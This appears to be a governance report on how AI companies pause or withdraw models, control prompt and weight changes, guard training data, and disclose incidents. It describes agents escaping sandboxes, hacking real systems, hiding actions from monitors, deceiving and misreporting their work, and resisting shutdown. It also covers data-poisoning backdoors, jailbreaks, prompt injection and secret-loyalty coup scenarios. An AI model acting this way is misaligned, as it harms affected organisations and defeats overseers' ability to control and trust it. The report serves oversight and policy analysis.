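In 2024 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that developers might keep using a model even after catching it misbehaving. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* urges safety researchers to plan for companies that knowingly deploy a scheming model, one that secretly works against its developer's safety measures. Such a developer might at least spend a much larger share of its resources on containing the risk.

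The share-of-harm calculation implies that a penalty large enough to make a developer shut down one model may be too small to make it shut down a more useful one, because the developer would lose more by stopping it. Evidence of misbehaviour is also rarely clear. A single alarming incident could come from a bug or a badly written test, and people whose targets depend on the model have a strong incentive to prefer that explanation.

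### The pauses and withdrawals of 2026

Shlegeris was writing about a hypothetical case, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to make several decisions of roughly this kind.

| Case | What stopped | For how long | What kept running | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | All customer access | June 12 to July 1 | Every other Claude model except Mythos 5, which the same order covered | The US government restricted access; Anthropic extended this to everyone |
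| OpenAI's summer pause | A late stage of training on its latest models | Two weeks; until August 28 for the largest run | Released products and much other research | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's summer pauses | Hacking tests and riskier training on unreleased models | From a brief halt to several weeks; some training was still on hold on August 31 | Released products and other training | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 | Released products and new launches | OpenAI |
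| GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | For good; a successor came out on November 17 | GPT-6 Astra and other models | OpenAI |

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses the reward signal, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause and described the "great cost and delays" of securing the company's research systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest run on August 28 but was still holding back some smaller ones.

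On August 7, OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra, then its next flagship model, because early tests suggested it might be capable of serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%, as researchers had mostly moved to other models. The July shutdown had cut training far more sharply, so a director who hears that a company has "paused" should ask for its total computing use as well as the figure for the paused model.

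In September, OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company announced on October 23 that training had resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it began about September 20. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2, so either that date is wrong or OpenAI waited more than two weeks to stop.

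Before restarting, OpenAI barred its frontier training from the internet and had teams of agents try to break out. The agents succeeded by exploiting previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. In a separate pilot review, Redwood Research and METR, another outside evaluator, found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI also added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its range of models during the pause, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

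OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence from 2026 that a company will give up income voluntarily. OpenAI confirmed the decision on September 28, one day before its developer conference (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

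But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra only 50 days later, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It therefore gave up a few weeks of sales of an improved version. A customer who wants to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard can ask for its results on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 did badly on.

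Anthropic paused some testing and training after disclosing on July 30 that its Claude models had got into real organisations' systems during security tests. Reuters reported that the company stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly stopped its own. It also stopped the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of that training had resumed by August 31. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explained that some training environments would stay off until staff had reviewed them by hand, and others until the company had a better automatic monitor.

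Fable 5 is the only case where customers lost a product they were already using. Anthropic released the model on June 9. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from access, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it ended access for everyone.

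The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, and it objected that nobody had shown it evidence of a broad bypass, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also makes the system refuse harmless requests more often. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. The order worked regardless of how much of any harm Anthropic expected to bear, but if Anthropic's tests are right, it also shut down a product over a weakness that competing products shared.

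These cases don't fully test Shlegeris's argument, because the companies voluntarily stopped only training, testing and a model nobody was yet paying for. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, comes closest to what he described. In a simulation of the July hacking test, without the public version's safeguards, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs. In the post reporting this figure, OpenAI does not propose withdrawing Sol, and argues that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the July break-in.

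That may well be true, and it would be a good reason to keep selling the model. It also fits Redwood's expectation that a developer would keep going and spend more on containment. OpenAI estimates that its new internal monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. The misbehaviour also differed from scheming, because both companies' models seemed to be trying to complete their assigned tests rather than pursuing goals of their own, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

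### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

A company can also promise in advance to stop. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing increasingly dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will carry on and the world may end up less safe.

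That is a real problem with a promise made by one company. But competition is likely to be closest when stopping is most expensive, so the new condition excuses Anthropic in many of the situations people wanted the pledge for. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is.

Anthropic voluntarily paused some of its work in the summer of 2026, so the newsletter Transformer's headline *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) was premature. But outsiders did lose a rule they could have held the company to if it had chosen to continue. Without that public promise, Anthropic also has less to lose by continuing.

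### Users who want the system back

Users can make it harder for a company to shut down a system. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, the model behind that spring's flattery problem, then restored it after users protested. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). This was 641 days after the model's release and 190 days after GPT-5 replaced it as the default.

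*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 13% expressed practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model, about 27% expressed emotional attachment, and 6.3% expressed both. Roughly two-thirds expressed neither. Many paying customers objected to losing the choice itself, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Because the posts came from campaigners, they cannot show how the average user felt.

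*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of the new model's abilities. The posts about work routines suggest this is too simple. But the paper also reports a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally responsive can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If so, a company that trains a model to build attachment also increases the revenue it would lose by withdrawing the model.

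Users get angry quickly. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compares Reddit posts from before and after several model releases. For GPT-5, the change in opinion over roughly the first nine days correlated strongly (r = 0.78) with the change over the full period. One user called GPT-5 a disaster but calmed down after finding the older models in the settings menu. Keeping the old model available for a while can reduce the pressure on a company, but this doesn't help when the old model is the one causing harm.

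### Task completion and interference with shutdown

In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Developers may have unintentionally encouraged this by rewarding finished tasks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a remark by their co-author Stuart Russell that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. This applies even to a machine with no fear of death, because it cannot finish a task once it is switched off.

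In training, a model typically gets a high score for completing a task and little for stopping halfway. Training therefore strengthens the behaviors that get the model past obstacles, such as a missing file or a denied permission. If a stop command looks like another obstacle, the model may learn to get past that too, even though nobody rewarded it for resisting shutdown. Customers pay for finished work, so developers also have a commercial reason to keep rewarding completion.

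The incidents of 2026 partly fit this explanation. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic blamed its own incidents in part on a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". But breaking into a system to finish a test is different from resisting a shutdown, and one of Anthropic's models stopped its attack once it identified the account it had entered as unrelated to the exercise. Ambiguous instructions could also explain some of the interference. A developer could investigate by training two copies of a model, giving only one of them full reward for obeying a stop command, and then trying to shut both down.

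Training can apparently reduce the wider problem of models overstepping their limits. GPT-6 Astra made no break-in attempts in the simulation where Sol made so many, and still solved some tasks legitimately. The next version, GPT-6.1, was worse at staying within its authority, so a company has to repeat such tests for every release.

### A checklist for a shutdown arrangement

- **Trigger.** Ask which observation stops the system, and what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, the most serious alerts from its internal monitoring go to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The trigger also has to detect the problem in the first place. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits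 had given no warning of misalignment as severe as its incidents revealed.

- **Authority.** Ask for the names of the people who can stop the system without permission from anyone responsible for its revenue, and who replaces them at night. A board committee with power to halt a release is too slow for a 30-minute alert, so staff need authority of their own. Restarting should require more approval than stopping.

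- **Partial options.** Ask what the company can turn off separately. If one feature brings in $10m of the $100m in the earlier example but causes $400m of the harm, the company has a reason to remove it once it expects to bear more than 2.5% of that harm. OpenAI's monitor can stop a single task, and Anthropic restarted its training environments one by one. But Anthropic had no way to separate users by nationality, so a restriction on some of them became a shutdown for all.

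- **Rehearsal.** Ask when staff last stopped the live system on purpose, how long it took and what else failed. OpenAI's break-out exercise tested whether agents could escape, which is a different skill from withdrawing a product that millions of people use. A useful drill moves real customers to a fallback model and back again. Evaluators embedded in the company could watch it and confirm the result.

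- **Cost.** Ask for an estimate, made before any emergency, of what each day of shutdown would cost and who would bear it. It should cover refunds, idle hardware and staff taken off other work. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy from early April, according to Gizmodo. If managers would lose their bonuses by stopping the system, the company should change the bonuses before it needs the switch.

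## Controlling changes inside the company

A company needs an emergency shutdown less often if it catches bad changes before they reach users. Change control is how a company proposes, reviews, tests, approves, logs and, if necessary, reverses a change. Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, is the best public evidence of what happens when change control is weak. In 2025 xAI had to explain three embarrassing changes to Grok's behaviour in less than five months.

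### February 2025: the instruction to ignore critics of Musk and Trump

Shortly after xAI released Grok 3, users of X found a new line in its system prompt instructing it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could see the line because xAI had deliberately left the prompt public.

xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the line once users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said Musk had not been involved.

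Babuschkin announced no new controls. In his view "the system is working as it should", because users had been able to read the prompt and object. Openness did work in this case, but if his account is right, one employee could change what Grok told the public about the company's owner without a second person's approval.

### May 2025: South Africa

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone edited the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions, such as what a baseball player earned or how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said the edit violated company policy by adding instructions to give a specific response on a political topic.

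Users noticed the same day. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, with documenting the problem first. Asking Grok about its instructions didn't settle the matter, because its answers conflicted. Some users got the reply that it had been instructed to treat the genocide as real, while CNBC got the reply that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea.

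xAI did not say who was responsible. It did say that it already had a review process for prompt changes and that the person had circumvented it, according to Neowin (2025). xAI restored the old prompt and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

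### July 2025: antisemitic posts

On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI turned off Grok's replies that day and apologised late that Friday. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed a piece of code rather than a person. The company said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had restored old instructions it no longer meant to use, and that they were live for 16 hours.

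To find the cause, xAI's staff ran experiments, including removing parts of Grok's instructions to see what changed. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the company blamed three passages. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI concluded that these passages, including the instruction to be engaging, had led Grok to set aside its core values to engage users, and to reinforce hate speech already in the conversation.

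xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and that it would publish the bot's new prompt. It also promised tests of performance and behaviour, and thanked the X users whose feedback had helped identify the problem, according to The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025).

But xAI had also changed Grok on purpose a few days earlier. Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and Fast Company (2025) suggests that the turning point came in June, after a gunman killed the Minnesota politician Melissa Hortman. PolitiFact, citing The Verge, reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI added public instructions telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI had the code and ran the experiments, so it may well be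 right about the old instructions. But it also had a reason to prefer an explanation that didn't involve a change its owner had just advertised. The Decoder found that the prompt xAI issued after the apology still told Grok to assume bias in the media.

### What published prompts leave out

Soon after xAI promised to publish its prompts, the July episode showed that the published record was incomplete. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness appears nowhere in xAI's published prompt history. The company was copying prompts to GitHub by hand. Willison recommended updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live, which would also remove the temptation to leave something out.

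Automatic publication can still miss changes, because a prompt is often a template with blanks that software fills in for each conversation. If the published text includes the line "Follow these house rules: {rules}", the company can rewrite the house rules every day without changing the published line. An auditor therefore needs a sample of complete prompts as the model received them, with the blanks filled in.

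Text from users can get into these blanks too. In August 2026 Grok posted offensive messages after users exploited the profile descriptions on X, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). The same report says Musk had blamed "adversarial prompting" when Grok praised him extravagantly. In IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026), Grok's own explanation is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text the model reads. Chatbots' explanations of their own behavior are unreliable, but this one fits. A review of xAI's prompt would not have covered users' profile descriptions.

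Some behaviour does not correspond to any instruction in the prompt. In July 2025 xAI admitted that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, searched for what Musk or the company had said so that it could align itself with them. According to the statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the model inferred this behaviour from the fact that it was xAI's product. xAI then added a line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis. The Decoder reports that Grok's criticism of Musk and Trump remained muted in April 2025, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training or different search results could explain that.

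A company can also change its product through a setting on its own servers. In July 2026 a security researcher known as Cereblab found that Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, was uploading users' entire code repositories. In one test the request was about 192 kilobytes, while the upload reached 5.1 gigabytes. Hours after Cereblab published the findings, xAI's servers began sending the tool a setting that stopped the uploads. The company released no new version and issued no official notice, according to a Russian-language report, *Илон Маск пообещал удалить все данные пользователей после скандала с утечкой кода* (2026). This case concerned data collection, but the same kind of setting could change a model's instructions without notice.

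### The change-control procedure

Software companies have used most of the following steps for years. The delays are rough estimates for a one-line prompt change. A change to the reward signal takes far longer.

1. **Write the specification.** The company states how the system should behave, including how it should treat the company's owner. If xAI had a rule that Grok must treat Musk like any other public figure, the employee in February would have known that the edit was forbidden. The document stops nobody by itself, but reviewers need it to judge the later steps. It takes weeks to write and then adds no delay unless a change requires an amendment.

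2. **File a change request.** The author submits the exact wording, the reason for it and the expected effect on answers. In February this would have meant writing down that Grok should ignore evidence against Musk, which might have been enough to end the matter. The July update probably looked like routine code, so the form should ask whether the model will see any text that it doesn't see now. Filling it in takes about 15 minutes.

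3. **Get a second person to review it.** This would very likely have stopped the February edit, whose author asked nobody. It failed in May because someone could get round it, so the software has to refuse any change that lacks a second approval. In July a reviewer would have needed to see the complete prompt before and after the update, since the code alone might have looked harmless. Review takes an hour or two, and longer at three in the morning. For emergencies, one person can have the power to restore an approved version but not to write a new one.

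4. **Test it before release.** Staff run the complete system, including the code that assembles the prompt, on a fixed set of questions. This would probably have caught the May edit, because it affected ordinary conversations. If an edit spoils 5% of all answers, 100 ordinary questions will produce at least one bad answer with probability $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. The February edit affected only questions about misinformation. If one question in 10,000 is about that, a random set of 100 has only a 1% chance of including one, so the tests must ask about the owner deliberately. (These rates are invented.) To catch the July fault, the tests would have had to include conversations that already contained extremist posts. Automated tests take about an hour, and human testers add days.

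5. **Sign the approved version.** The software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and the approvers sign it with their digital keys. The servers then refuse to run anything without a valid signature. This would have blocked the edits in February and May, unless the editor also controlled the approvers' keys. It would have blocked the July instructions only if the signature covered every piece of text that the company's code can insert. Signing takes seconds, but building the system takes months and rules out quick fixes on the live service.

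6. **Record it in a tamper-evident log.** Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so $h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n)$, where $e_n$ is the new entry and $H$ is the hash function. If someone deletes or rewrites an old entry, every later hash stops matching. An administrator could recalculate the whole chain, so an outsider should regularly receive a copy of the latest hash. The log would not have prevented any of the Grok incidents. It would have shown which account made the May edit, and allowed an auditor to check xAI's explanation for July. It adds almost no delay.

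7. **Monitor the live system.** Software samples answers and alerts staff to unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in mentions of South Africa. That could have caught the May edit within minutes. The February edit made Grok leave something out, which is harder to spot, so monitoring should also repeat the test questions on the live system. Releasing a change to 1% of users first limits the damage but delays the full release by several hours.

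8. **Reverse it if necessary.** The company keeps the last approved version ready and lets the staff on duty restore it before they understand the fault. xAI noticed the July problem in the morning, and 16 hours after 11 p.m. is 3 p.m., so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after staff knew, if both times are Pacific. Reversal saves time, but the company has to keep old versions in working order. It should also log the reversal as a change and tell users, which xAI didn't do when it switched off Grok Build's uploads.

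With the whole procedure, a small prompt change takes most of a working day instead of a few minutes. This is a significant delay for a company that adjusts its prompts several times a week. The company can reduce the delay by using a shorter procedure for changes that cannot affect the model's output, such as correcting a date. Somebody other than whoever wrote the change has to decide which procedure applies, or staff will classify all their own changes as small to avoid the longer one.

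### Protecting the model and its training data

An engineer who wanted a model to favour one politician could hide that preference far better in the model's weights than in its prompt. The weights are the billions of numbers that the model learns in training, and nobody can read them the way a reviewer can read a prompt. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) sets out how developers can protect models against secret or unauthorised modification.

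An attacker could train a corrupted copy of the model and substitute it for the real one. To prevent this, Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing each saved version of the model and regularly comparing the hash of the model in use with the approved one. Releasing a model should require several people's approval, and a log should record who approved it, which tests it passed and how it was meant to behave. These checks are much harder during training, because the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. Saving everything at each training step would allow a full reconstruction, but would probably take too much storage for now.

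The easier way to corrupt a model is through its training data. Outsiders can plant text on public websites and hope that a developer collects it. They can also influence some later training by giving a chatbot's worst answers a thumbs-up. But most of the data for the later stages of training is private, so tampering with it requires an insider. An insider can also study the company's filters and write examples that get past them. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably check this data less carefully than text from the internet.

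Filters can't solve the problem alone. An Anthropic study found that 250 malicious documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. Banerjee and Aarne put each document at about 1,150 tokens (word fragments), or 287,000 tokens in all. If a filter catches 99.9% of them, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as many:

$$\frac{287{,}000}{1 - 0.999} = 287 \text{ million tokens}$$

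About 290 million tokens is only 0.00029% of the 100 trillion assumed for training a very large model. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, a model used as a filter missed the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

Developers therefore have to control who can change the data. Banerjee and Aarne propose using storage that nobody can overwrite, requiring several people to approve each change to a dataset, and recording where every item came from and what staff did to it. They also recommend planting known bad examples to check that the filters still work. Dividing the filters among separate teams stops any one employee from learning how to get past all of them, but it also slows the work, may make the filters worse, and gives more power to the few people who understand the whole system. Many of these measures reduce productivity enough to discourage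 companies from adopting them.

Banerjee and Aarne think commercial pressure does little to overcome that reluctance. They argue that the market rewards availability (the service stays up) more than integrity (nobody has tampered with it). An outage costs a company revenue the same day, while a tampered model can go on earning money. They acknowledge that companies also have reputations to protect. But the Grok incidents embarrassed xAI only because the results were so visible, and a subtler change would have done the company no harm until someone noticed. Banerjee and Aarne are arguing from incentives and don't measure what companies spend, though a director could easily do so by comparing the budgets for keeping the service running and for detecting tampering.

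### The executive who can overrule the procedure

All these controls restrain employees but not the chief executive, who can order the change, appoint the reviewer and dismiss an engineer who refuses to sign. If the change violates the specification, the executive can have the specification rewritten first. For example, the instructions that xAI added over the July 4 weekend followed the owner's public wishes and appeared in the published prompt, so even a perfect change-control system would have let them through.

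Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Junior engineers have less authority but direct access to the training systems. A company that watches only its junior staff overlooks the leaders who can tell them to tamper with those systems.

Change control still makes an executive's task harder because more people have to take part, and each leaves a signature that an investigator can find later. The protection is stronger if changes to the procedure itself must go through the procedure, and if one of the required keys belongs to someone the executive can't dismiss. But an executive who replaces the employees with AI systems would need far fewer people to cooperate.

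### Secret loyalties

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe an extreme version of that possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that the leader of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which is a hidden objective to favour a particular person or organisation. Such a system would appear to serve its users while working for the leader.

They accept that this would be very difficult today. Researchers have trained models to conceal their aims, but the deception is basic and easy to discover, and the work requires so much technical effort that colleagues would probably notice. But they argue that once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, a chief executive could order obedient systems to build the loyalty into the next generation, with few or no humans watching. Each generation could then pass it on to the next. Outside auditors might miss it because they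 had weaker AI tools than the company, or because the company didn't let them examine the training data and the model's internal workings. Governments and armies might eventually buy these systems, and the chief executive could use them to seize power.

Many of the remedies Davidson and colleagues propose extend ordinary change control. Different human teams would run different stages of development, and several people would review all the code. The company would take a fingerprint of each model after training, keep copies in several places and check regularly that the model still matched. Security would have to hold against the most senior executives as well as outsiders. The company's own AI systems would refuse to help insert a secret loyalty, and staff would review logs for attempts to make them help. Testers would also try to plant a secret loyalty in realistic conditions, to see whether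 anyone caught them.

Other remedies give people outside the leader's control a chance to intervene. Auditors would get access to the training data, the code and its edit history. Governments would buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted supplier could not control all of it. Employees would have legal protection for reporting what they saw.

A leader who wanted power could first remove many of these safeguards, as Davidson and colleagues concede. But they argue that a government can't by itself change the terms of service for the AI systems it buys, and that removing transparency measures or shared decision-making would hurt other powerful people, who could resist. They also suggest that most leaders would seize power only if the opportunity was already there, so even removable safeguards could prevent many attempts. That seems plausible, but such safeguards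 offer less protection against a leader who plans years ahead.

There are good reasons to doubt that the full scenario is likely. It requires AI systems that surpass top human experts, a leader willing to attempt a coup, a loyalty that survives repeated retraining, auditors who miss it, and armies that depend on these systems. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that detection tools may improve as fast as methods of concealment. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the abilities needed for a sophisticated secret loyalty, but they expect this could change soon. They consider foreign governments the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely.

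The Grok incidents are weak evidence about how hard it is to hide tampering. Users soon found the February and May edits, but those edits were crude, and the public knows only about the changes that somebody found. A company has a reason for these controls even if it doesn't believe in AI-enabled coups. A model that quietly recommends its owner's other businesses would require much less advanced technology than a coup and could start making money at once.

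## Deciding what must be disclosed, and to whom

A company with good change control has an accurate record of every change to its system's objective, but outsiders see only what the company chooses to publish and what the law requires it to disclose. AI companies still disclose much more by choice than by legal requirement.

### What companies publish voluntarily

One way to compare these publications is by whether each would expose a particular secret, such as an instruction telling a chatbot to favour one hotel chain.

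| Document | What it reveals | What it omits | Would it expose the hotel instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model specification and its old versions | Intended behaviour, and which rules take priority | Reward signals, and whether the model follows the text | No, unless the company writes the favouritism down |
| Published system prompt | The exact wording of standing instructions | Other layers, other products, text that software fills in | Yes, if the published prompt is complete |
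| Release notes | The date, the users affected, a short description | Reasons, test results, changes the company considers minor | Only if the company mentions it |
| System-card addendum | Test scores before and after a change | The training or instruction behind the change, effects nobody tested | Only if a test compares hotels |
| Misalignment report | Cases where a model departed from its instructions | Changes the company intended | No |

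Old versions of a specification are useful mainly for comparing wording, as the Raines' lawyers did to build part of their case. The published prompt is the only document in the table that can contain the instruction itself, but a company can easily publish only part of it, as xAI did with Grok's.

A system card is the report on testing and risks that a developer publishes with a new model, and an addendum updates it when the model changes. Addenda can clear up confusion when different versions of a model share a name. In August 2026 OpenAI replaced the models in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, while Codex, its coding product, kept the old versions under the same names. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), published the day the change began, distinguishes the old and new versions by month of release. A customer who recorded only "GPT-5.6 Sol" in an audit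 file would not know which version had produced an answer.

The test scores can also be wrong. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier test. Recording the correction in the system card's dated change log, as OpenAI did, is good practice, but a buyer who read the card in early September would have to check it again to learn of the change.

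### OpenAI's misalignment reports

OpenAI started its newest form of disclosure after outsiders exposed an incident it had not made public. On September 4, 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Its leadership had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

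OpenAI announced its new procedure on September 16 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on earlier incidents. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed deadline.

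*OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the July break-in at Hugging Face would have gone on OpenAI's reporting track without a deadline. There are sensible reasons not to set a deadline, since a company may need to warn a victim and fix a security hole before it publishes the details. OpenAI can also issue a preliminary notice while it investigates. But the cases that outsiders most want to hear about are likely to be complex, and OpenAI has promised only to report these eventually. A board could set its own limit, for example by requiring a preliminary notice within ten business days unless a named director signs a written reason for delay.

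The six reports are more candid than a typical release note. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* describes training runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes telling later instances of itself to hide mistakes and invent missing data. Such notes appeared in about 2% of its internal summaries. Another model found a password-like key exposed online, used it without permission and then made up earnings figures. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that in October 2025 a model that could not find a source for an answer uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it. The public learned of that case eleven months later. OpenAI warns that the reports describe individual incidents and cannot show how common misalignment is.

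The framework's main limitation for undisclosed changes of objective is OpenAI's definition of misalignment, which Gulf News gives as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. If OpenAI secretly told ChatGPT to favour a hotel chain and ChatGPT obeyed, the model would be doing what the company intended and there would be nothing to report. Ignoring the instruction and recommending the best hotel, however, could count as misalignment. Because the framework covers models that depart from the company's intentions, someone else has to check the intentions themselves.

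### Two changes to ChatGPT

OpenAI has handled disclosure both well and badly within about a year. On October 29, 2026, it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. The change affected users on the free and Go plans and those not logged in. Plus and Pro subscribers would get the new version only after reaching their limit on the main model. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that OpenAI published an addendum with mostly unfavourable results the same day.

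| Test | October 7 version | October 29 version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The average answer in the health test shrank from 3,361 characters to 2,970, about 12%. Because OpenAI had already adjusted the main score for length, shorter answers alone should not explain why that score fell. The 3.05-point drop in the mental-health score is probably not due to chance. The new version's standard error was about 0.97 points. If the old version's was similar, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.97^2 + 0.97^2} \approx 1.37$ points, less than half the drop.

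The updated model also made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, although fewer than the August model. OpenAI showed these results in a chart without figures. According to Infobae, the site Mixed noted that OpenAI's announcement had no comparative results for the reduction in flattery. Readers of the two documents could therefore see much of what the change had made worse but couldn't check the claimed benefit. They also couldn't tell who had decided that the trade-off was worthwhile, or whether shorter answers saved OpenAI money.

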